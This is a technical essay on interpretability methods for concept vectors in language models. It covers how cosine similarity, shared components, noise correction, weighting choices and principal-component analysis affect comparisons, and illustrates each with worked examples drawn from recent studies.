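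*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) examined three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts taken from different communities. GPT-4o estimated the writer's scores from each post on 26 scales of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk. Of the variance in these scores, 72 to 74 percent was between posts by the same person, and the rest was between people. On these figures, one post is weak evidence of its writer's lasting character.

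But the larger share includes measurement error, possibly a lot of it. Harry and colleagues scored each post by two methods, and the two sets of results for the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06. They argue that noise can't explain the large share because the share is nearly the same on all 26 scales and with both methods. But a scorer that is equally noisy on every scale would produce the same pattern. A study of dispositions needs the three-post design, but the percentages don't yet measure how much people vary.

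### Trust between Katherine and Alice

Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, did build vectors with a direction in mind. They wanted to know which of five theories of trust best matches a language model's internal representation of trust. They tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model that EleutherAI released in 2021. It is far weaker than current models, so the result may not carry over to them.

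For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories that show it and 100 that show the opposite. All the stories are about Katherine and Alice, two software engineers on the same team. The stories for willingness, for example, show Alice either willing or unwilling to help Katherine complete her work. Every concept also has a version with the roles reversed. Debnath and colleagues write *trust1* for Katherine's trust in Alice and *trust2* for Alice's trust in Katherine.

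They used all the tokens in these stories to build a difference-in-means vector at each of GPT-J's 28 layers, then averaged the 28 vectors into one vector of 4,096 numbers.

To decide what counts as a high cosine, they built 60 vectors, two for each of 30 general concepts. Half the concepts were positive, such as happiness and pride, and half were negative, such as anger and greed. About a fifth of the cosines among these vectors were above 0.6, so they set the threshold there.

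They then compared trust1 with 20 concepts from the five theories. Confidence scored highest at 0.92, followed by experience and reputation at 0.90. Alice's competence scored 0.85 and her honesty 0.74. Dependency scored only 0.18, Alice's benevolence −0.14, and Katherine's willingness to take risks −0.85.

Each theory's score is the average over its own concepts. Castelfranchi and Falcone's socio-cognitive theory, in which trust is a mental state built on beliefs about the other person's competence, willingness and predictability, scored highest, at 0.73. Marsh's theory, in which trust is a probability that the other person will act beneficially, was second, at 0.70. Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's representation of trust aligns most closely with Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. The last column of the table is a further calculation from their cosines.

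| Theory | Concepts | Average cosine with trust1 | Concepts above 0.6 | Lowest concept | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 10 | 0.73 | 8 | dependency, 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Marsh | 9 | 0.70 | 7 | dependency, 0.18 | 0.76 |
| McAllister | 5 | 0.67 | 4 | dependency, 0.18 | 0.79 |
| McKnight | 6 | 0.66 | 5 | benevolence, −0.14 | 0.83 |
| Mayer | 9 | 0.45 | 5 | risk, −0.85 | 0.62 |

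Dropping each theory's lowest-scoring concept changes the ranking, so that McKnight's theory comes first and Castelfranchi's ties with McAllister's. Castelfranchi's theory has the most concepts above the threshold partly because it has the longest list. McKnight's has a higher proportion above the threshold, with five out of six compared with Castelfranchi's eight out of ten.

The negative result for risk is also weak evidence against Mayer's theory, in which trusting someone means being willing to make yourself vulnerable to them because of what you expect from them. In the stories, Katherine is willing or unwilling to take a risk *to help Alice*, which is closer to courage or generosity than to relying on Alice.

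### Pleasantness and shared wording

The high cosines could arise because competence, honesty, cooperation and reliability are all good qualities in a colleague, and each vector runs from a bad scene to a good one. This would be a simpler explanation than any theory of trust.

The threshold does little to rule this out, because it comes from a mixture of positive and negative concepts. The 60 vectors form 1,770 pairs, of which 870 are matching (both concepts positive or both negative) and 900 are mixed. The top fifth, which is the 354 pairs above 0.6, could consist entirely of matching pairs. If it does, about 41 percent of matching pairs exceed the threshold, and a positive concept with no special connection to trust would pass roughly two times in five. Of the 20 trust-related concepts, 14 pass, which suggests that they share more than pleasantness. Comparing trust with happiness and pride,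 which are among the 60, would be a more direct check. If trust is as close to pride as it is to competence, its closeness to competence is weak evidence of a special connection between the two.

Pleasantness also doesn't predict the two negative cosines. In the benevolence stories, Alice either helps Katherine kindly, expecting nothing in return, or deliberately acts to harm her. No contrast in the study is more clearly between good and bad, yet its cosine with trust is −0.14. The cosine for Alice's willingness to help is 0.89, even though its positive stories should be very similar to the benevolence ones.

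The opposites may account for part of this gap, since willingness is paired with declining to help and benevolence with spite. Someone who distrusts a colleague may also hold back, so stories of distrust may resemble stories of unwillingness more than stories of spite. The value for risk, −0.85, is so extreme that it is worth checking the data Debnath and colleagues released to rule out an accidental swap of the two poles.

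Shared wording could also explain the similarity, because habits of phrasing may not cancel out the way the names and the office setting do. In the paper's example of willingness, Alice takes the initiative to plan a team event because Katherine is busy. In its example of unwillingness, Katherine asks Alice for help, *but* Alice suggests that she contact IT support *instead*. If GPT-4o's stories of distrust, incompetence and unreliability also tend to consist of a request followed by a "but", all these vectors will share that pattern. A few words strongly affect the average over a one-line story. The average over 28 layers also doesn't show whether the similarity is already present in the earliest layers, where activations mostly reflect which words a text contains.

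### What swapping the roles would add

The directed design can avoid both problems. According to the theories, Katherine's trust in Alice should depend on *Alice's* competence, so trust1 should be closer to competence2, where Alice is the competent one, than to competence1, where Katherine is. Pleasantness and phrasing should affect both cosines about equally, so a difference between the cosines would be much better evidence of a representation of trust than the value of 0.85 alone. Debnath and colleagues used the theories to choose one direction for each concept and scored the theories on those directions only.

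Comparing trust1 with trust2 would show whether the vectors contain a direction at all. Let s be half the sum of the two vectors and h half their difference, so that trust1 = s + h and trust2 = s − h. If the two vectors have equal length, s and h are perpendicular, and the share of each vector's squared length that depends on who trusts whom is

(1 − cosine of trust1 and trust2) / 2.

A cosine of 0.8 would put that share at 10 percent. Some of it would be sampling noise, since two vectors for trust1 made from separate halves of its stories would also differ a little. If trust1 and trust2 had as high a cosine as those two vectors, they would stand for "colleagues in a trusting scene", and the labels 1 and 2 would mean nothing. The algebra for swapped roles makes this outcome likely, because Katherine trusts or distrusts in both sets of stories used to make trust1.

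### Categories, hierarchies and relations in theory

Theories of how language models represent concepts cover some logical types better than others. Park, Choe and Veitch began in 2023 with binary contrasts, such as male and female, in which paired words differ in only one respect. They gave a formal account of how such a contrast, which has two ends and no natural zero, can correspond to one direction, and they defined a special inner product for comparing directions.

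Many concepts, such as *animal*, are not contrasts, so in a 2024 paper on categorical and hierarchical concepts, Park and colleagues gave each such concept its own vector, with a length as well as a direction. A category such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish corresponds to a solid figure with one member at each corner. They derived that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is perpendicular to the general concept's vector. They found this pattern in a Gemma and a Llama model for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary organized by meaning.

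This result matters when comparing concepts of the same kind by cosine. Suppose the vector for *emotion* has length 3, and that fear and joy each add a step of length 2, perpendicular to it and to each other. By Pythagoras, fear and joy both have a squared length of 9 + 4 = 13, and their dot product is 9. Their cosine is 9/13, or about 0.69, only because both are emotions. A model could in principle represent *passing state* and *lasting trait* in the same way, as general concepts above fear and honesty. All states would then share a component that dispositions lack. Subtracting the average of a list of only emotions would remove that component, while subtracting the average of a mixed list would leave part of it.

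This theory concerns words that a model may write next. It does not cover the order of the parties in a relation or the conditions under which a disposition shows.

Hernandez and colleagues studied relations directly in 2023, in work that also used GPT-J. They asked how a model gets from one entity to another, for example from a musician to the musician's instrument. If s is the activation for the subject and o the activation from which the model produces the answer, the simplest candidate is

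o ≈ Ws + b,

where W is a square table of numbers that transforms s, and b is a vector. For about half of 47 relations, a single W and b reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. For others, such as the one from a company to its chief executive, the approximation was poor.

A relation of this form is a map rather than a direction. In GPT-J, W has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or almost 17 million, and a concept vector has 4,096, so the cosine between them is undefined. The relation reduces to adding one vector b only when W leaves s unchanged, as in the step from *king* to *queen*. Trust also differs from these relations because a story has to establish that Katherine trusts Alice, whereas the model learned in training which instrument a musician plays.

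Relations can still have single vectors of another kind. Todd and colleagues (2023) showed models a few examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and averaged the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Adding the result, which they called a function vector, to an unrelated prompt often made the model carry out the task. The function vector specifies which relation to apply, and the rest of the network computes the answer. The cosine between two function vectors therefore compares tasks, regardless of who or what is being related.

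How a model keeps track of who fills which role in a text is a separate question. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that assign attributes to several people, such as the country each one lives in. They found that the models add matching vectors to a person and to that person's attribute. Swapping these vectors between people changed which country the model gave for each person. If models handle trust similarly, the information about who trusts whom is mainly at particular tokens, and averaging over the whole story blurs it.

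### Whether comparing the kinds is a category mistake

One could object that a cosine between the vectors for fear and honesty is meaningless, however carefully a researcher measures it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term *category mistake* for statements such as "Saturday is in bed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, Ryle took the oddity of that sentence, compared with the acceptable "Gilbert Ryle is in bed", to show that Saturday and Ryle belong to different categories. Ryle also endorsed the conditional analysis of dispositions, on which honesty is not something that happens in a person, as fear is. Asking how similar the two are would therefore be a category mistake.

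The objection would also rule out sensible comparisons that people make all the time. For example, fear is a state, while cowardice and generosity are dispositions, but fear is more like cowardice than generosity because cowardice is a tendency to give in to fear. Philosophers also disagree about what a category mistake is. The encyclopedia entry offers no definition, and Quine dismissed the view that sentences containing category mistakes are meaningless as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

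Concepts that differ in type in language need not differ in type in a network. *Afraid* and *honest* can both follow "she was", and both change what a character is likely to do next, so a network trained to predict the next token may well represent them in the same format. Whole trait theory gives a psychological reason to expect a shared format for states and traits with the same content.

But a network can also have its own types of concept. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle, and some relations behave like maps from one representation to another. Fear, trust and honesty all have vectors, but this isn't evidence that they share a format, because taking the difference in means between any two sets of texts produces a vector. We need experiments to find out whether these kinds of concept differ inside a model.

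The story with the wallet and the bread could supply one. A researcher would build a vector from honest and dishonest acts, then take the difference in activations over the bread paragraph between the stories where Katherine returned the wallet and those where she kept it. If that difference points along the vector across many different openings, the model represents honest people and honest acts in a similar way, and one vector can serve for both. If the difference is reliable but points in another direction, the model retains some information about Katherine, but a vector built from honest acts doesn't measure it.

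## What a cosine between two concept vectors shows

Whether the difference over the bread paragraph points along the honesty vector is a question about an angle. For two vectors a and b, the cosine of the angle is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the length of a. Because the formula divides by the lengths, the strength of a vector doesn't matter: a vector and ten times that vector have a cosine of 1. The formula gives no scale for judging a value such as 0.3, so researchers often compare it with what chance would produce.

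### The chance level

Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If we represent them as unit vectors and rotate the space until one lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the other. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.014 in Gemma 3 27B, where d is 5,376.

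*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the cosines among 500 concept vectors in this model. The researchers built the vectors with the single-token recipe from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using 100 common nouns as the baseline. The cosines have a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281, and that standard deviation is about twenty times the one expected by chance. If the cosines roughly follow a bell curve, about 92 percent of pairs are more than two chance standard deviations from zero. The concepts include garlic, scorpions, irony and silk, so most of these pairs can't be closely related, and passing this threshold doesn't help identify the pairs that are.

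The test is easy to pass because random directions use all 5,376 dimensions equally, whereas activations vary mostly along a few directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) put the effective number of dimensions in their data at under 100, in a space of 8,192. Cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.011 in 8,192. The cosines between the 500 concept vectors are spread as widely as those between random directions in only about 13 dimensions.

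In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) compared cosines with the chance level in models that produce both text and images. They built one vector for each concept from sentences and another from pictures, and counted a cosine over 2/√d as above chance. In the middle layers of one such model, UniAR, the two vectors for happy against sad have a cosine of 0.47, which is 30 chance standard deviations. The cosine for peaceful against chaotic is only 0.14, but that is still nine standard deviations.

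Cosines between mismatched pairs, such as the sentence vector for happiness and the picture vector for size, would be a stricter baseline, because those vectors are also confined to the directions that activations use. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* makes a similar comparison. It measures the cosine between a concept's vector and the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. For emotions, the average was 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in another. These averages are several times the chance level, but the paper still compares each value with the cosines between the same vector and the directions for the names of other concepts in its group.

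### A component that vectors share

Suppose that a = s + u and b = s + w. Here s is a component that both vectors share, and u and w are their own parts, equally long and perpendicular to s. The dot product is |s|² + u·w, and each vector has a squared length of |s|² + |u|². If the own parts are also perpendicular to each other,

cos(a, b) = |s|² / (|s|² + |u|²).

The cosine is 0.5 when s is as long as u, and 0.8 when s is twice as long. More generally, if the shared component makes up a fraction f of each vector's squared length and the own parts have a cosine of c, then

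cos(a, b) = f + (1 − f)c.

When f is 0.5, the cosine goes from 0 to 1 as c goes from −1 to 1. A cosine of 0 therefore means that the two vectors' own parts point in exactly opposite directions.

For example, suppose a model has three numbers per activation, and its vectors for anger (2, 2, 0), boredom (2, 0, 2) and calm (2, −2, 0) share a component s = (2, 0, 0), which comes from comparing stories with encyclopedia text. Anger has a cosine of 0.5 with boredom and 0 with calm, so it seems similar to boredom and unrelated to calm. Removing s from each vector changes these cosines to 0 and −1, so anger is unrelated to boredom and opposite to calm.

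Removing the shared component made a large difference for the mathematical concepts. With non-mathematical text as the baseline, texts about a specific structure scored 98 percent as high on the vector for its parent (a broader structure that includes it) as the parent's own texts did, but they also scored 91 percent as high on the vector for an unrelated structure. Subtracting the family's mean changed these figures to 76 and −3 percent. The score for telling parents from unrelated structures rose from 0.63 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the ten main axes of variation among the texts was less effective and left the average cosine at 0.78, probably because those axes describe how the texts differ, whereas the offset from the baseline is something they share.

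An outside baseline does not always produce a large shared component. The 500 vectors from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also use an outside baseline, but their average cosine is close to 0, presumably because the baseline nouns appeared in the same request as the concept words.

Centering alone fixes the average cosine. Abrahao (2026, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*) therefore withdraws claims that relied on such averages in an earlier version of the paper, and recommends looking at how the cosines are spread around their average.

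Shared components can also come from the wording of prompts. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce steering vectors from written instructions such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". One version also reads the prompt that the steered model is answering, along with the model's activations on it. This version produced similar vectors even for different concepts, which Sun and colleagues attributed to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure. A version that sees only the instruction produced vectors that were much less similar. But it steered less well, scoring 0.51 against 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2 in Gemma 2 2B, so some of what the vectors took from the prompts was useful.

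Removing a shared component discards meaning when the concepts really have something in common. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built emotion vectors for Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, from recordings of ten speakers. Each vector was the average activation for an emotion minus the average for neutral speech. The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise were alike, and the main axis of the four vectors (the fourth was sadness) accounted for over 60 percent of their total squared length. Kuli then projected out part or all of this axis before steering the model toward anger, and had a classifier estimate the probability that the resulting speech was angry:

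| Part of the shared axis removed | Probability of "angry" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.18 |
| half | 0.29 |
| all | 0.02 |

Real angry speech scored 0.72. The axis evidently contains something needed for speech to sound angry, perhaps the high arousal that Kuli says the three emotions share. Removing half of the axis may have helped because the full vector made the speech sound happy more often than angry.

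Removing the whole axis also changed the cosine between anger and happiness from +0.69 to −0.56. Removing the main common axis from three similar vectors leaves remainders that nearly sum to zero, and three vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −0.5, whatever they represent. The negative cosine therefore doesn't mean that anger and happiness are opposites.

Centering removes less than projection. It subtracts the same amount of s from every vector, so if joy is more pleasant than relief, that difference remains. Projection removes the whole axis, including that difference. In either case, a researcher can't tell from the cosines whether s is style or meaning, but can find out by measuring how strongly s responds to texts that differ only in style, or only in arousal.

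### Noise in the vectors

A shared component usually raises cosines, whereas noise lowers them. A concept vector is an average over a limited number of texts, and other texts would give a slightly different vector. Call the extracted vectors a + e and b + f, where a and b are the vectors that unlimited texts would give, and e and f are errors. If the errors are independent, they add nothing to the dot product on average, but they do make the vectors longer. Let r_a be the share of the first vector's squared length that is not error, |a|² / (|a|² + |e|²), and define r_b in the same way. Then, approximately,

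observed cosine = true cosine × √(r_a r_b).

Two vectors for the *same* concept, built from separate samples of the same size, have a true cosine of 1, so the cosine between them is an estimate of r_a. This leads to the correction

true cosine = observed cosine / √(r_a r_b).

If the observed cosine is 0.30 and both agreements are 0.45, the corrected cosine is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) traces this correction back to at least Spearman in 1904.

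The agreements have to apply to vectors built from the full sample. Researchers usually split their texts in half and compare the two resulting vectors, each of which has twice the error variance of the full vector. If the halves agree at r, the agreement for the full sample is

2r / (1 + r),

a step that *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) also uses for brain recordings. If 0.45 is the raw cosine between two halves, the full-sample agreement is 0.62, and the observed 0.30 becomes only 0.48. For the corrected cosine to be 0.67, the full-sample agreement must be 0.45, which corresponds to a cosine of just 0.29 between halves.

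*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), a study of compressed models, works out what agreement to expect for a difference in means. With n texts on each side, two vectors from separate halves have an expected cosine of about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Here ρ is the distance between the two true averages, in units of the noise's standard deviation along a single dimension. The formula assumes the noise is equally large in every dimension. With d = 4,096 and ρ = 4, the cosine between the halves is 0.09 for 100 texts, 0.49 for 1,000 and 0.91 for 10,000. A low cosine between two vectors built from 100 texts each may therefore be due to noise alone.

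**Independent samples.** The correction's most important assumption is that the errors in the two vectors are unrelated. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), which uses a similar correction, explicitly assumes that errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the signals. Errors that two concepts share raise the observed cosine, and the correction then magnifies that increase. If the two halves of one concept's texts share errors, perhaps because they cover the same scenarios, their agreement is too high and the correction is too small.

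A common way of building concept vectors breaks this assumption. Suppose a researcher builds vectors for two concepts by subtracting the average of the same baseline texts from each concept's average, using as many baseline texts as texts for each concept. Sampling error in the baseline average then enters both vectors. If 45 percent of each vector's squared length is signal, the other 55 percent is error, and half of that error comes from the baseline. Two concepts whose true vectors are perpendicular would still have a cosine of about 0.275. An observed cosine of 0.30 would be almost entirely due to the shared baseline sample, yet the correction would raise it to 0.67.

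Splitting the baseline texts as well solves this problem. The researcher compares one concept's vector from the first halves with the other concept's vector from the second halves, then does the reverse and averages the two cosines. Each concept's agreement with itself also comes from separate halves, so all the cosines are based on the same sample size. The researcher can therefore divide the cosine between concepts by the agreement within them without further adjustment.

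In Kuli's recordings, the anger vector from five speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger vector from the other five, and 0.60 with the surprise vector from other speakers. If surprise vectors from different speakers match about as closely as anger vectors do, the corrected cosine between anger and surprise is 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92. Yet a classifier trained on the same layer's activations distinguished angry from surprised speech with 88 percent accuracy for speakers it had not been trained on. A cosine near 1 therefore means that the difference between two concepts is small compared with what separates both from neutral speech, and the model may still distinguish them.

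Kuli attributes about a third of the similarity between emotions to shared voices, because the cosines were about a third lower when the vectors came from different speakers. But each of those vectors was also built from half as many speakers, which makes it noisier. With agreements of about 0.62, the formula predicts that halving the sample would by itself lower the cosines by about a fifth. Shared voices therefore probably account for less than a third of the similarity.

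The correction removes only random error, which averages out. If all the positive texts are more polite than the negative ones, both halves contain that difference, and a corrected cosine of 0.67 may still reflect similarity in politeness.

The correction needs agreements well above zero, because small errors in low agreements change the result a lot. With observed agreements of 0.10, a cosine of 0.05 is corrected to 0.50. If the true agreements are 0.15, it should be 0.33, and if they are 0.05, it should be 1. In simulations for *Measured or Real?* (2026), the product of the two estimated reliabilities was zero or negative in a sizable share of the runs with low reliability, so the correction had no usable divisor. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* flags or discards such cases as too poorly measured.

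Noise does not explain every low cosine. In Emu3.5, another model Zeng and colleagues studied, the sentence and picture vectors for happy against sad have a cosine of 0.09. Even with the lowest agreements they report for such vectors, correcting for noise raises it to at most about 0.14, far below UniAR's 0.47.

### Uneven activation spaces

Activations are spread unevenly around zero. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that even the activations of randomly chosen words in models such as GPT-2 tend to have high cosines with each other. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of this effect to a few coordinates with very large values. Even one such coordinate can greatly change a cosine. For example, if two unrelated lists each contain 4,096 numbers that are typically about 1 in size, their cosine is near 0. Setting the same coordinate to 64 in both lists raises the cosine to about 0.5.

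Recent models have the same property. Zeng and colleagues measured the average cosine between activations of randomly chosen text tokens at the middle layers of three models, then measured it again after scaling the activations to length 1 and centering them.

| Model | Raw activations | After scaling and centering |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Liquid | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

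How much a constant offset in the activations inflates the cosine between two concept vectors depends on how the vectors were built. Zeng and colleagues point out that the offset cancels when one average is subtracted from another, so centering the activations leaves a difference in means unchanged. Averages of raw activations, such as role vectors before centering, keep the offset. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that centering reduced the average cosine between the centers of activation clusters in Pythia-160m from 0.36 to 0.002.

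However, subtraction does not remove unequal variation. If activations vary much more along some directions than others, differences between averages will tend to be large along those directions. A few of these directions can then determine the cosine between two concept vectors, and the result can also depend on how much weight a researcher gives them.

### The choice of inner product

The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product used to calculate it. The ordinary dot product gives every coordinate the same weight, while other inner products weight coordinates differently.

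Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, with variances 1 and 9, and the concept vectors are (3, 1) for trust, (3, −1) for honesty, (1, 2) for fear and (−1, 2) for shame. The ordinary cosine is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8 between trust and honesty, and (−1 + 4) / 5 = 0.6 between fear and shame. Multiplying each product by the variance of its coordinate changes the first cosine to (9 − 9) / 18 = 0 and the second to (−1 + 36) / 37 = 0.95. Dividing by the variance instead raises the first cosine and lowers the second.

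| Inner product | Trust and honesty | Fear and shame |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| weighted by variance | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| weighted by inverse variance | 0.98 | −0.38 |

The ranking of the two pairs reverses, although the vectors are the same.

The behavior of some networks gives no reason to prefer one of these rows over another. Tripling a layer's second number and dividing the next layer's weight for it by three leaves the network's outputs the same but changes the cosines. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this kind of change on small image classifiers. In a network that reads handwritten digits, a transformation that left every prediction intact changed the cosines between activations by 0.13 on average. Cain connects this result to 2024 work by Steck and colleagues on matrix factorization, which can represent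 users and products as vectors whose dot products predict ratings. Rescaling the product vectors doesn't affect the predictions if the user vectors are rescaled in the opposite way, so the cosines between products can be arbitrary.

The argument is weaker for language models, because their layers normally divide an activation by a quantity proportional, or nearly proportional, to its ordinary length before using it. Stretching one coordinate would change that length, and the next layer's weights couldn't fully compensate, so ordinary length affects the computation. Ordinary angles may still be the wrong measure of similarity, because the layers then weight some directions far more than others.

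A better way to choose is to ask what the comparison is for. If the vectors are for reading texts, one can ask whether they give similar readings. The covariance between the readings of vectors a and b over a set of texts is aᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The covariance-weighted cosine

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

is therefore exactly the correlation between the two sets of readings. It depends on the texts as well as on the vectors, and directions in which the activations barely vary hardly affect it.

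Ying and colleagues tested this measure on probes for truthfulness in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each probe on one dataset, tested it on another, and weighted the cosine between the two datasets' probes by the covariance of the test data. This weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in test performance, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, it explained at least 95 percent each time, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1 percent. Part of this success follows from the definition, because a probe trained on the test dataset separates that dataset's true and false statements almost perfectly, so another probe whose readings correlate with it will do well too.

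The inverse weighting suits differences in means better than probe weights. As Haufe and colleagues showed, multiplying a probe's weights w by Σ gives the pattern p = Σw, which is the counterpart of a difference in means. For two probes and their patterns,

w₁ᵀΣw₂ = p₁ᵀΣ⁻¹p₂.

Covariance weighting for the weights and inverse-covariance weighting for the patterns thus give the same cosine. Using covariance weighting for both kinds of vector would not make their cosines comparable in this way. For differences in means, covariance weighting compares the readings the vectors give when used as probes themselves, while inverse-covariance weighting compares the readings of the corresponding probes that would cancel the noise.

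Inverse weighting also needs a lot of data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses it to remove similarity that comes only from uneven activations. With this weighting, the cosine between two directions falls from +0.47 at the input layer to about 0 at layer 10 and −0.23 at layer 30. But the paper estimates each layer's covariance from 600 activations, which leaves most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions with no measured variance. To make the inversion possible, the method adds 0.001 to every variance. Any part of a vector that lies in an unmeasured direction therefore gets a weight of 1,000, which comes from that constant and not from the model.

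Park and colleagues' causal inner product can be used to compare steering vectors by their effect on the output. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes how it uses the covariance of the model's embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, instead of the covariance of activations. At the last layer, a token's score is essentially the dot product of its row with the activation, so adding a vector to the activation changes each token's score by a specific amount. The causal cosine between two vectors is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the score changes they produce. A value of 1 means that both vectors promote and suppress the same tokens in the same proportions.

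This interpretation holds best near the output, because a vector added at a middle layer passes through many further computations before it affects any token's score. The measure also counts every token equally, so thousands of rare tokens can outweigh the common ones. Not all of the theory's predictions carry over to concept vectors built from texts. The study of mathematical concepts did not find Park and colleagues' perpendicular steps from general to specific concepts, even with their estimator. Its author notes that these concepts are defined by texts and have names several tokens long.

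### Comparing regions instead of directions

A low cosine between two concept vectors doesn't rule out a shared direction, because each of these inner products compares only two directions and a concept may involve several. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth, such as facts and definitions, were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each one. All these kinds of truth therefore had a direction in common, which training on one kind had not found.

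Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues represent a concept by a *conceptor*, a filter that keeps many directions to different degrees. If the activations for a concept have variance r along some axis, the filter multiplies an activation's component along that axis by r / (r + λ), where λ is a positive constant. Axes with large variance pass almost unchanged, and those with little variance nearly disappear. For comparing two concepts, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues keep the k strongest axes of each and compute

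overlap = (sum of the squared cosines between every axis of one concept and every axis of the other) / k.

The overlap is 0 if the two regions are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. It is also the average share of squared length that a direction in one region keeps when projected onto the other. In all five models, the region for sentiment and the region for expressions of depression overlapped more with each other than either did with the region for political leaning.

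The extra directions can contain relevant information. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues held back one group of texts, such as reviews from one domain, and measured how much of its difference in means lay in the region fitted to the other groups. At the models' final layers, a region of 20 directions captured 14.5 to 56.2 percentage points more of that difference than the single line through the averages. They caution that the extra directions may also reflect topic or wording.

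With k = 1, overlap is the square of the cosine, so cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 both give an overlap of 0.36. A region has no positive or negative end, so overlap can't distinguish honesty from deception if both lie along the same axes. The overlap expected by chance also depends on k and on how many dimensions the activations effectively use. Two random regions of 20 directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average overlap of 20/4,096, or about 0.005. If the activations effectively use only 100 dimensions, the average is 0.2.

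Noise also has to be treated separately when a measure compares more than single vectors. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) studied how well the variation among scenes in one kind of data, such as captions, matches the variation in another. Caption wording adds noise, and averaging over several captions reduces it. The formula 2r / (1 + r) and its extension to larger samples are exact for this measure if the noise lies in the same directions as the differences between scenes. If much of the noise lies in directions where the scenes hardly differ, averaging improves reliability faster than the formula predicts.

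## Principal components of a family of concept vectors

A family of 1,036 concept vectors has 536,130 pairwise cosines, too many to read one by one. Principal-component analysis summarizes the family with a few ranked axes. The best-known findings about concept vectors, such as that emotions in a model vary mainly in pleasantness, concern these axes. Like cosines, the axes depend on how the vectors were built, but they also depend on which concepts are in the family.

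### The method on four vectors

Suppose a model has two numbers per activation, the first tracking pleasantness and the second liveliness. A researcher has built four vectors from named opposites:

- warmth against coldness: (3, 1)
- honesty against deception: (3, −1)
- playfulness against seriousness: (1, 2)
- calm against excitement: (1, −2)

The four vectors, stacked as rows, form a 4 × 2 matrix V. For any axis p of length 1, the sum of (v·p)² over the four vectors is the part of the family's total squared length that lies along p. The first principal component is the axis with the largest sum, the second is the axis with the largest sum among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. These axes are the eigenvectors of VᵀV. In this example they are the two coordinate axes, because the columns of V have a dot product of 3 − 3 + 2 − 2 = 0. The squares add up to 20 in the first column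 and 10 in the second, so the first principal component is the pleasantness axis, which accounts for 20/30, or 67 percent, of the total squared length.

That is the uncentered version. The centered version first subtracts the average of the four vectors, (2, 0), which leaves (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The squares now add up to 4 for pleasantness and 10 for liveliness, so liveliness is the first axis, with 71 percent of the total. Subtracting the average removed most of the pleasantness because all four original vectors point toward the pleasant side.

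They do so only because of the order in which the researcher wrote each pair. Writing *deception against honesty* and *excitement against calm* reverses two of the vectors, to (−3, 1) and (−1, 2). The uncentered result stays the same, because (−v·p)² equals (v·p)². But the average is now (0, 1.5), and after it is subtracted, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 20 and those of the second coordinates to 1.

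| Poles | First axis, uncentered | First axis, centered |
|---|---|---|
| as listed | pleasantness, 67% | liveliness, 71% |
| honesty and calm reversed | pleasantness, 67% | pleasantness, 95% |

Uncentered PCA is therefore safer for vectors built from named opposites. Emotion vectors measured from their grand mean already average zero, so centering doesn't change their principal components. Role vectors need centering because otherwise their first component would mostly reflect what all activations have in common.

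In both versions, the sign of an axis is arbitrary because p and −p give the same sums. Hollowell fixed the signs for the emotion axes in advance with lists of anchor words, so that *cheerful* falls on the positive side of the first axis and *furious* on the positive side of the second.

### How many axes a family uses

The participation ratio counts how many axes effectively share the variation. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the sums of squares along the axes, then

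participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

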